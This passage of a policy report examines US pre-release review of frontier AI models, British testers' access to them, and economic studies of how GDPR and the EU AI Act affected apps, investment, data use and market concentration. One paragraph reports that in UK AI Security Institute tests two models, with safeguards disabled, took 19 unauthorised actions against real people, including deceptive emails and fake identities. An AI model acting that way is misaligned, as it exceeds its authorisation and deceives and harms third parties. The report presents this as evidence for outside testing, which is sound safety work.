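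Others with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, told Nolan that the arrangement looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described uncertainty as a central concern for the industry, because companies can have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

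The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the June order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences and protect critical infrastructure. Developers acknowledge the danger, and Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

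Defenders can also point to the clause that disclaims licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats that clause as ruling out an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. It also praises the order for creating a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which any future mandatory system would need.

The clause only prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into one section of the order. It does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export-control law, so a developer that declines to join the voluntary framework still risks losing its product through export controls. So far, one company has reportedly refused a request and lost its models for 19 days, while another agreed and launched broadly after 12 days. Two cases cannot show that the government will always punish a refusal, but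 other developers would be unwise to ignore them.

Both sides could be right, because the cyber risk may justify a review and the review may still be badly designed. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She notes that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption strength and computer performance while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review without revealing the tests. De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would reduce uncertainty without making the review less strict.

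### Access for British testers

In September the US review reportedly began to limit outside testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has typically tested leading models before their public release. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Kelly, Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

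Neither company has publicly confirmed the request, and neither replied to Kelly's questions before publication. A senior US official, speaking anonymously, defended it to Politico, saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". Kelly writes in the article's opening that the institute will not get access to the models, but the Politico report it relies on describes a delay until US agencies finish testing. The evidence therefore better supports a reported request to let US testers go first than a permanent refusal.

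The request is consistent with the June order, which gives the US government access before any other trusted partner. In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described this exclusive preview as part of a wider shift toward treating frontier AI as a matter of national security. Anthropic said that the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards alongside the US government in the weeks before the June launch. The policy may be newer than the official suggested, or American agencies may have gone first in the past too.

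The order of testing matters because both companies had already launched their models by the time Politico published its report. If the institute gets a model only after the US review, and the developer launches as soon as the review ends, British testers lose their chance to find problems before the public does. They can still use the released version like any other customer, but with less access than they have had before.

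The institute's July tests show what such access can reveal. Its researchers switched off important cyber safeguards and gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails and fake identities on the software site GitHub. The tests caused these incidents, which shows that outside testing also needs better controls. The institute published its findings. By contrast, according to De Mooy, the US administration reportedly told its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its model assessments. If American agencies test first and publish nothing, and British testers start only after launch, people will begin using new models with less independent information about their dangers.

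## Statistical studies of GDPR: product exit, entry and investment

The American holds of 2026 involved three models from two companies, too few for statistical analysis. GDPR took effect for millions of firms on a single day, 25 May 2018, and economists have compared apps, investments and data use before and after it. Their studies can detect losses that don't appear in launch records, including products that nobody built.

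### The apps that disappeared from Google Play

In the best-known study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million Android apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019. No complete list of apps existed, so they started with a partial list and added the similar apps that Google suggested for each one until the list stopped growing. They then checked every app once a quarter. The study is a working paper and does not seem to have been published in a journal.

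Google Play held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million during 2018. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until the autumn of 2017, compared with 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018, when GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had driven out about a third of available apps.

Some details fit that conclusion. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave as apps that asked for none. Apps that earned money from in-app purchases, and so depended less on personal data, were less likely to leave. The departing apps had also received few updates, which suggests their developers did not think them worth the cost of compliance.

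Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with, because GDPR covers developers anywhere who serve Europeans. They tried six countries culturally or linguistically distant from the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. In the year after GDPR, 42.1% of EU-developed apps left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% in the six countries. They took this as a sign that the law had affected apps everywhere, but the same figures would appear if something unrelated to GDPR had removed apps worldwide.

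### Google's clean-up

Within days, Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at the University of Oxford, proposed such a cause in *Response*. They argued that Google had begun its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and that Google, rather than the developers, had removed many of the missing apps.

Their best evidence is the daily count of apps. It began to fall on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before GDPR applied, when 116,654 apps disappeared in one day. Another half million were gone by the end of April. The count then held steady until 19 May and fell by a further 750,000 by October. More than 40% of the decline therefore came before the last week of preparation for GDPR. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have left on the same day, so the first drop looks like a bulk removal by Google. Quarterly data cannot separate the April losses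 from those after GDPR applied.

Apple's store offers a rough comparison. Its number of apps hardly changed in the first half of 2018, then fell by about a tenth over the following quarters, continuing a decline that began in 2016. If GDPR had made a third of all apps unviable, Apple's store should have lost more.

Janßen and colleagues' evidence also gives the critics some support. Apps that vanished from the German version of Google Play vanished outside the EU too, though a developer worried about GDPR could have withdrawn an app only from Europe, which brought in less than 18% of the store's revenue. The researchers also surveyed German app developers in October 2019. Of about 650 who gave usable answers, only 6.5% had permanently deleted an app because of GDPR, and another 13.7% had taken one down temporarily. The true share is probably higher because the survey missed developers who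 had already given up, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that GDPR removed a third of the market.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Kollnig and Binns point to a rule, announced in December 2017, that apps must support a recent version of Android, but the articles they cite describe a requirement for new and updated apps from late 2018, too late to explain losses that spring. They also note that downloads rose by about 16% in 2018, but the departing apps accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so downloads could have risen whatever the cause of the exits. They accept that GDPR may have made some apps unviable. A third of the market is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the exits GDPR caused. Without Google's removal records, nobody outside the company can say how far below that limit the true figure lies.

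### The apps that never appeared

Joel Waldfogel, one of the app study's four researchers, thinks the exits matter little because so few people used those apps. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), he conceded that Google had done some cleaning up, but he emphasized the fall in new apps.

Only 44% of apps appeared in the researchers' data in the quarter they launched, so a simple count would have understated launches in recent quarters. The researchers therefore compared each quarter's new apps after the same interval. By that measure, launches of new apps fell by 47.2% after GDPR. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%. The number of successful new apps thus fell by nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers could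 not reliably predict which apps would succeed.

Google's clean-up explains this result less well, because launches on Apple's store also fell by about half. Kollnig and Binns suggest that better screening and search kept poor new apps off Google Play, but those changes would not have affected Apple's store.

Launches on both stores began to fall after the middle of 2017, which Janßen and colleagues explain as developers anticipating GDPR. But when they searched online forums for Android developers, they found almost no discussion of the law before 2018, so developers are unlikely to have cancelled many projects because of it in 2017. A maturing market could also have reduced launches on both stores. The Oxford critique therefore seriously weakens the exit estimate but weakens the entry estimate less. GDPR probably contributed to the large fall in new apps, but the study cannot show that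 it caused the whole decline.

### How missing apps become a welfare loss

Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce users' consumer surplus by about a third. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They used a model of how people choose apps, because nobody can observe the value of an app that was never made.

In the model, each person decides every quarter whether to take up an app and which one. Each app has an average appeal, which the researchers inferred from its usage, and each person also has their own tastes. More choice helps people because it raises the chance that something suits them. How much it helps depends on how alike the apps are, measured by a number, *σ*, between 0 and 1. If *σ* is 1, apps are perfect substitutes and users lose nothing when half of them disappear, while if it is 0, users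 lose nearly half of the benefit. The researchers estimated *σ* at 0.361, based on how usage per app changed with the number of apps.

They then took the apps available before GDPR, deleted 47.2% of them at random and calculated the surplus again. The result is close to a simple formula:

*share of surplus left ≈ (share of apps left)^(1 − σ)*

With 52.8% of apps remaining, this gives 0.528 to the power 0.639, or about 0.66, a loss of roughly a third. The full model, which allows for people who choose no app, gives 32%. The estimate varies considerably with the assumptions.

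| Assumption | Estimated loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 32% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes (*σ* = 0.75) | 13% |
| Apps are more distinct (*σ* = 0.25) | 34% |
| A third of apps go missing instead of 47.2% | About 20% |
| Developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |

The last row deserves more weight than the headline figure. Random deletion assumes that developers have no idea which of their apps will succeed, but they must have had some idea, since the number of successful apps fell a little less than the total. In the study, a weak correlation of 0.12 between predicted and actual quality reproduced this pattern, and using it instead of random deletion almost halves the estimated loss.

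The estimated loss depends just as much on how much of the decline GDPR caused. If GDPR accounted for only half of the fall in launches, the simple formula gives a loss of about 16%, even if apps were deleted at random. All of these figures describe the long run, when every older app has gone and launches have stayed low. The average app in the data was more than a year and a half old, and a tenth were nearly four years old or more, so the full loss would take years to arrive.

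### Investment in young companies

Many new products need outside money long before launch, so a fall in investment can be an early sign of products that will never appear. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in US funding after GDPR from the change in EU funding over the same period. The result is the effect of the law, provided that funding in the two places would otherwise have moved in parallel.

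That first version covered only July 2017 to September 2018 and found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU. With data from January 2014 to April 2019, the estimate rose to 26.1% fewer monthly deals, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31% for companies that depended more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A later article, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), reported a 17.8% drop in first funding rounds.

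The comparison group is a weakness here too, though a smaller one than in the app study. When an American investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two. The estimates may therefore overstate how much funding Europe lost. But GDPR also burdens American companies with European customers, which would make the estimates too small.

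In a revised paper on transatlantic investment, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries more and less exposed to data rules, in Europe and the United States, before and after GDPR. This newer design rules out some other explanations, such as a general slump in European funding, which would affect both kinds of industry. They found that exposed European industries had a 19.2% relative decline in the number of funding rounds with American investors and no European ones. A boom confined to American data companies could produce the same result, but the evidence that GDPR reduced investment is stronger than the evidence that it reduced the number of apps in the app store.

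### Data use and the kind of innovation

A company can also keep its product on sale and change how it works. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studies this using a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they bought. It compares firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms that used them only in the United States, about 37,000 in total, allowing for different trends by industry and by earlier usage.

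Two years after GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and used 15% less computing. Some of this difference could reflect firms moving data to their own servers, where the cloud provider would not see it, but the results were similar for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers. In the researchers' model, the change is equivalent to a 22% rise in the cost of data. Because data is a small part of firms' spending, total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software and less elsewhere. Evidently, a rule can greatly change how firms handle data without making their products unprofitable.

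GDPR seems to have changed which products German firms developed. *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, a summary from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, reports that 40% of all German firms said the law had affected their innovation. In *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) analysed the survey behind that research and found a substantial shift from developing entirely new products to incrementally improving existing ones. They attribute this to firms reorganising their data, which showed them ways to improve their current products, and to compliance work, which left less capacity for new ones.

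An earlier version by the same researchers found that overall innovation activity had increased. Rammer, Blind and Niebel (2022) noted in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* that the shift also appeared among the smaller group of firms that thought GDPR had helped them. Complaints about the law were therefore a poor guide to which firms made the shift.

Demirer and colleagues cite a 2022 review by the economist Garrett Johnson and list other studies of GDPR. Most of these studies found less data-driven activity after GDPR, including fewer tracking tools on websites and lower revenue from online sales, and some found more concentrated markets. But one group of researchers found that the remaining data became more valuable to advertisers, and another found no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks.

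### Whether doubt or cost did the damage

The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016, two years before it applied, so firms knew the text in advance but not what regulators would accept. If this uncertainty was the main reason activity fell, activity should have recovered as regulators clarified the rules, whereas compliance costs would have kept it low.

| Outcome | Between adoption and application | Soon after application | Later |
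|---|---|---|---|
| New apps on Google Play | Falling after mid-2017, from about 200,000 a quarter | About 100,000 a quarter | About 60,000 a quarter in 2020 |
| EU deals involving American investors | No significant change | Up to 26% fewer | About 15% fewer by the end of 2019 |
| Data that European firms stored in the cloud | Little change | A growing gap with American firms | About 35% less after seven quarters |

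The storage figure comes from *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the working paper. The widening gap seems to reflect a lasting cost more than temporary uncertainty, although firms may also have needed time to delete old data. App launches did not recover either, which suggests a lasting cost or a cause other than GDPR.

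Venture deals come closest to the pattern uncertainty should produce. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that deals fell most sharply in the first ten months and then partly recovered. The recovery might mean that uncertainty had eased, or that American investors had found a way around the problem, since they increasingly joined deals led by Europeans.

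Differences between investors are a better clue to the role of uncertainty. A start-up's compliance costs are the same whoever funds it, yet the number of deals led by Americans fell by 20.6% and the number led by Europeans by 13%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to uncertainty, which is harder for distant investors to resolve. Courts had not tested the new duties, and investors could not be sure whether start-ups could rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent, the same question that held up Meta's AI training six years later. Many start-ups also depended on Google, Facebook or Apple, which announced their own compliance rules only around the date the law began to apply. Another possible explanation, which the 2021 article by Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledges, is that American investors had better opportunities at home.

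Surprisingly little happened in the two years before May 2018, when uncertainty about the law should have been greatest. Consumer-facing start-ups were an exception, since INFORMS reports that their deals fell soon after the law was adopted. Many other firms were probably not paying attention to the law, so they had no reason to postpone anything because of it. Demirer and colleagues cite a survey in which only 10% of firms expected to comply before the deadline.

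The models do not separate the effect of legal uncertainty from that of compliance costs. Janßen and colleagues model GDPR as raising the cost of making an app and lowering the revenue from running it, so they count any effect of legal uncertainty as a cost. Demirer and colleagues' 22% estimate also combines routine compliance work with the risk of a fine.

In the German survey of developers, 86% named administrative burdens as a challenge, 47.5% named additional costs and 36.9% named a lack of knowledge about the law's details. Only the last concerns uncertainty, and some of those developers may not have read existing guidance. About 8.6% had prepared an app and then not launched it because of GDPR. One developer reported removing several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation", which is as direct an example of withholding products because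 of uncertainty as any in these studies. But 39% of the respondents made apps as a hobby, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a frontier AI developer with a legal department would respond.

None of these studies can therefore show how much of the damage came from uncertainty. To measure that, researchers would need to compare places that had the same rule and compliance costs but received clear guidance at different times. The comparison of Meta's AI training in the UK and the EU comes close, though it covers only one company.

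### Whether privacy improved

GDPR exists to protect personal data, so the loss of an app counts as a gain in safety only if the app threatened privacy. Within one quarter of the law taking effect, 29.7% of apps that requested at least one sensitive permission had left Google Play, against 15.6% of those that requested none. If about half of all apps were in each group, roughly two thirds of the departing apps had requested sensitive permissions. Waldfogel called their loss "probably just good news". The gain was small, though, because few people used them. Weighted by usage, the share of apps requesting sensitive permissions fell only from 75% to 71%. Permissions are also an imperfect measure, because they show what an app may collect, not what its developer does with the data.

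New apps also became less intrusive, partly because of a trend that had begun before the law. About 50% requested a sensitive permission before GDPR and about 44% afterwards. For every 100 apps launched before the law, 50 of them intrusive, about 53 were launched afterwards, 23 of them intrusive. Even if GDPR caused the whole decline, it prevented about 20 non-intrusive apps for every 27 intrusive ones.

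Janßen and colleagues valued the privacy gain from the drop in permissions at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year, and the loss from having fewer apps at $28.74. The comparison is shaky because converting the loss to dollars requires an estimate of how users respond to prices, and the researchers say they have little confidence in theirs. Using the 17.5% loss instead of 32% would reduce the $28.74 to about $16, much closer to the top of the range for privacy.

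The fall in stored data may have protected more people than the changes in the app store, since a company cannot leak records it no longer keeps. But Demirer and colleagues could see only how much data firms held, not whether the one-quarter reduction came from customer records or old website images.

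## Compliance costs and market concentration

GDPR raised the cost of handling data for firms of every size, but large firms can absorb it more easily. When a rule drives small firms out or stops new ones from starting, the remaining firms hold more of the market. AI regulation could have the same effect, and uncertainty about what the rules mean could strengthen that effect.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

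A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. The best-known estimate of such costs for AI comes from a study that the European Commission ordered for its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated that meeting the main requirements would cost €29,277 a year for one high-risk system, about 17% of the €170,000 they assumed a typical system costs.

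The estimate covers five tasks: making the system robust and accurate (€10,733), arranging human oversight (€7,764), keeping documents and records (€4,390), informing users (€3,627) and managing training data (€2,763).

Suppose two companies sell the same software for screening job applicants. Each charges €10,000 a year per customer and keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs.

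| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 5,000 |
| Revenue | €500,000 | €50 million |
| Profit before compliance | €50,000 | €5 million |
| Compliance cost | €29,000 | €29,000 |
| Compliance cost per customer | €580 | €5.80 |
| Share of profit lost | 58% | 0.58% |

The small firm could recover its cost by charging each customer €580 more, but the large firm would need to add less than €6 and could undercut it. At this profit margin, any firm selling less than €290,000 of the software a year would lose money on it. The example slightly overstates the small firm's disadvantage, because human oversight makes up more than a quarter of the cost estimate and probably costs more as more people use the system.

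The estimate leaves out the quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. The CEPS study put the cost of creating one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. With that upkeep included, the small firm in the example would lose about €50,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used such figures in 2021 to argue that one high-risk system could cost a small business up to €400,000. The think tank put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

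The CEPS researchers replied that this total rested on a misreading of their work. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI, and only to firms that were not already doing any of the required work. The Commission assumed that careful firms already did much of it, so it used a lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. At those costs, the small firm would lose 18% to 29% of its profit, which is much less than 58% but still a hundred times the large firm's share. All these estimates predate the final act and its 2026 amendment, so they are better evidence of how the burden is divided between small and large firms than of its size.

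Uncertainty also works like a fixed cost, because a legal opinion on whether a product is high-risk costs about the same whether the product has 50 customers or 5,000. A €20,000 opinion would take 40% of the small firm's profit and 0.4% of the large firm's. Many firms may need one. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The Commission's draft guidelines and the narrower definition of "safety component" have probably reduced that undecided share since.

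### How GDPR changed the market for website vendors

GDPR offers a test of this reasoning. Most websites load code from outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video and social media buttons. A visitor's browser contacts those vendors directly, so researchers can record which ones a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) did this throughout 2018 for more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that appeared to be a visitor in France.

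The average website used 14.5 vendors before GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week after, a fall of about 15%. Most of the drop came within days of the deadline. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for website vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Both values are very low, partly because the study counts all kinds of vendors as one market and each site uses many vendors at once. Among advertising vendors, the index rose 25%, from 348 to 436.

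Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites favoured large vendors because these vendors offered a better product or lower legal risk. They found little support for another common explanation, that people more readily agree to share data with companies they know, since concentration rose by the same 25 points at sites with and without consent tools.

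Business customers may choose AI suppliers in the same way. An employee of the forklift maker Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously, while many smaller software vendors had major deficits. If that is accurate, some of the move toward large vendors improves compliance. But customers who cannot check compliance may favour well-known vendors whether or not they comply better.

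GDPR's effect on website vendors partly faded. By the end of 2018, the average site used as many vendors as before GDPR, and overall concentration was back to its earlier level, though advertising remained 6% more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry over such practices until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that their initial caution was unnecessary. That would fit the option theory, because a site can easily drop a vendor and restore it if no bad news arrives. But vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before GDPR, so ordinary growth could have hidden a lasting loss.

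*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a much smaller shift. Google's overall market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising, and lost ground in video and website content delivery. Google's overall share rose even though it served about 2.4% fewer websites than before, because the market as a whole had shrunk.

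Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, found that Google's share rose by about three points in a week. Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Peukert and colleagues adjusted for existing trends and looked at six months rather than one week. Their data also came from computers in California, and GDPR covers American visitors only on websites based in the EU. Their estimate therefore partly measures how far websites extended European practices to visitors elsewhere.

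Neither study has an ideal comparison group. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, describes this as a common problem in the field, and concludes that economists have mostly, though not always, found that GDPR harmed firms. The evidence suggests that the market quickly shifted toward the largest vendors, but that this shift mostly faded except in advertising, the part of the market that regulators had criticised most.

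### Profits at small and large firms

Market shares do not show whether smaller firms lost money. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, examined the accounts of about 277,000 companies with patents between 2011 and 2020. They measured exposure by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to EU consumers, then compared more and less exposed firms before and after 2018. They left European firms out of the main analysis so that other changes in the EU economy would not distort the result. The bank Citi helped fund the work.

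Technology firms with high exposure lost 2.1% of their profits relative to others, while their sales did not change. Their one-off expenses rose, but their ordinary operating expenses did not. The loss was no longer statistically significant from 2019, which suggests that the main burden was the initial work of complying. Across all industries combined, Frey and Presidente found no significant effect.

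Frey and Presidente found mixed evidence on whether GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones. When firms were grouped by sales, small and large ones fared alike. When they were grouped by employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points larger for small firms, and when they were grouped by assets, only small firms had a significant loss. Frey and Presidente advise caution because their database contains too few small firms. It also cannot reliably distinguish a firm that closed from one that the database stopped covering, so a start-up that closed because of GDPR would not count as a loss. For both reasons, the study probably understates the harm to the smallest companies.

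Much larger figures still circulate. Frey and Presidente's earlier version, *The GDPR effect*, put the average fall in profits at 8%, and Tech Monitor's report on the same research gave falls of 4.6% at large IT firms and about 12% at small ones. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) cites a fall of 8.1% and credits it to Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, whose study of website vendors did not measure profits. The published estimate of 2.1% should replace these figures.

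### Size thresholds in AI laws

Legislators know about the fixed-cost problem, and several AI laws exempt smaller developers. The thresholds are based on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. In the EU, documentation and copyright duties begin at about 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Heavier duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, begin at 10²⁵. California and New York start at 10²⁶ and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

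The computing thresholds in American state laws exempt almost every developer. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 to count three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which puts them in the EU's top tier but outside the state laws. The true numbers are probably higher, since leading developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. Even so, no small company is near the American threshold. A developer that crosses it has more than $500 million in revenue, so it can easily afford to comply.

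But few small AI companies train frontier models. Most build products on other companies' models, so the thresholds matter little to them. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system does, so a five-person company that sells hiring software has largely the same duties as a multinational. The act makes some concessions to small firms, including simpler documentation forms and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

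The AI Act also sets lower maximum fines for small firms. For a breach of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the maximum is whichever is lower. The small firm described earlier, with €500,000 in revenue, could therefore pay at most €15,000, about half of what the CEPS study expected it to spend on compliance every year. An authority could still order the product off the market, and a customer might sue. But a small firm that doubts anyone will inspect it has little financial reason to comply, so a cap meant to protect small firms can make their products less safe. This weak incentive helps to explain the "calculated non-compliance" in the interviews by Hacker and colleagues.

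Small firms also take on legal uncertainty from the companies they deal with. A legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it did not know when adapting a model for another country would make it a "new" model and end its right to a transition period. BMW pointed out that companies that adapt a model heavily may take on duties, such as copyright compliance, that only the original developer can fulfil. A maker of hospital software described tenders that required a product to meet all legal requirements that "may apply", now and in the future, though its tool only helped doctors write letters and the company did not consider it a medical device. A vendor with a large legal department can negotiate such a clause, while a small one may have to accept an unlimited obligation or lose the sale.

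Thresholds also create a safety risk, because a model that is cheap to train can be dangerous. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. The EU's AI Office can place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the top tier. California's legislators considered giving their attorney general a weaker version of that power but dropped the idea. The EU can therefore regulate a small developer of a dangerous model more easily, but developers below its threshold cannot be sure that they will stay exempt.

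### Twenty-seven liability regimes

Removing a rule can also leave small firms worse off, according to Nannini, who examined the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. Courts could have ordered the maker of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the maker had breached certain AI Act duties, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the maker showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it expected no agreement on it.

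A revised EU law on defective products still covers injuries, damaged property and corrupted data. For other harms, such as discrimination or reputational damage, victims and companies must rely on the 27 member states' national laws. Nannini argues that large foreign companies handle this more easily than European start-ups. They already have lawyers in many countries, can spread the cost over more sales, and can enter Europe through the country whose rules suit them best, whereas a European start-up has to begin with the rules at home.

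Separate national rules could discourage start-ups from expanding abroad. If a start-up had to pay €10,000 for legal advice in each of the EU's 27 countries, selling in all of them would cost it €270,000 in legal fees. It might sell only at home instead, and that decision would not appear in launch records as withholding. Larger firms dislike fragmentation too. The German software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that complying with one act was easier than complying with 27.

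But the 27 regimes existed before the proposal and would have continued to differ under it, because the directive let member states keep rules more favourable to victims. France argued that existing national law made the directive unnecessary, and Czechia noted that no court cases had shown a need for it. The directive would also have made small developers easier to sue, so some of them may have gained from its withdrawal. Nannini's policy analysis has no new data, and its evidence on the cost of fragmentation comes from other fields, such as tax and medical devices. The claim that the withdrawal strengthened large firms is plausible but untested. The loss to people harmed by AI is clearer, because they no longer have the prospect of easier access to evidence.

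### What managers and founders say they would do

A randomised experiment gives better evidence than lobbying letters of how managers react to regulation. Lee, Larsen, Webb and Cuéllar surveyed more than a thousand US managers for *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, an academic study not commissioned by industry. They showed a randomly chosen group information about possible AI regulation, then asked all the managers about their plans.

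Managers who had read about regulation rated safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency as more important than managers who had not, and they intended to use AI less. An early version of the study found that information about a general AI law led managers to plan to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying AI software.

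Managers were randomly assigned to read about regulation, so the difference in answers almost certainly comes from the information. Those who read it paid more attention to the risks and wanted less of the technology, and both changes could affect safety. However, the experiment measured stated intentions rather than actual spending. Most of the managers were potential users of AI rather than developers, and they answered before chatbots became common. The experiment compared some information about regulation with none, so it cannot separate the effects of unclear rules from those of strict ones.

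In 2022 appliedAI and several national AI associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups and 15 venture capital investors about the draft EU AI Act. A third of the start-ups thought their systems would be high-risk, whereas the Commission had estimated 5% to 15%. Half expected the act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Trade associations have a reason to publicise such answers, and start-ups with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The gap in the high-risk estimates is more useful, because it suggests that many founders either feared duties they would not have or understood the category differently from the Commission. Clear guidance could reduce that fear without weakening the rules.

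In the later interviews by Hacker and colleagues, commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, the founder of a health technology company said that a start-up developing a high-risk device has to hire a chief technology officer and a regulatory officer on its first day. But Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment software company Empion, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible", since good engineers already document and test their systems. She complained that while no authority enforces the law, firms that comply now bear costs that their competitors avoid. Michael Kolain, of a German digital rights group, opposed a general delay but suggested lenient enforcement for small firms in the first two years. That would spare small firms for a while but prolong the disadvantage for firms that comply early.

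### When the largest companies stay away

Apple, Google and Meta have all withheld products although each can afford a €29,000 compliance bill, so the recorded cases do not fit the simple explanation that regulation drives out small firms. Meta withheld the most models of the four large companies in GovAI's release data, and it is also one of the richest. This pattern partly reflects where researchers have looked, because GovAI did not track small developers and a small company that skips Europe gets no press coverage. Still, a fixed compliance cost cannot explain why such rich companies hold products back.

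Fines tied to worldwide turnover can give large global companies more reason than local ones to stay out of a market. This works against the effect of fixed compliance costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose a global company earns €100 billion a year, €20 billion of it in the EU. The maximum GDPR fine of 4% would be €4 billion, or a fifth of its European revenue. A company that sells only in Europe risks at most 4% of its European revenue, unless that is less than €20 million, in which case the maximum is €20 million. Websites seem to have responded to this difference. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors, and they suggest the design of the fine as the reason. The DMA goes further by applying only to the largest platforms.

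If big companies stay out of a market, smaller rivals could in principle take their customers, but there is little sign of this in AI so far. In GovAI's records, EU users had to wait for the world's top-ranked model only once, so rivals have had few openings. When one big company withholds a product, customers can also usually get a competing product from another. For example, people without Meta's assistant in 2024 could already use ChatGPT.

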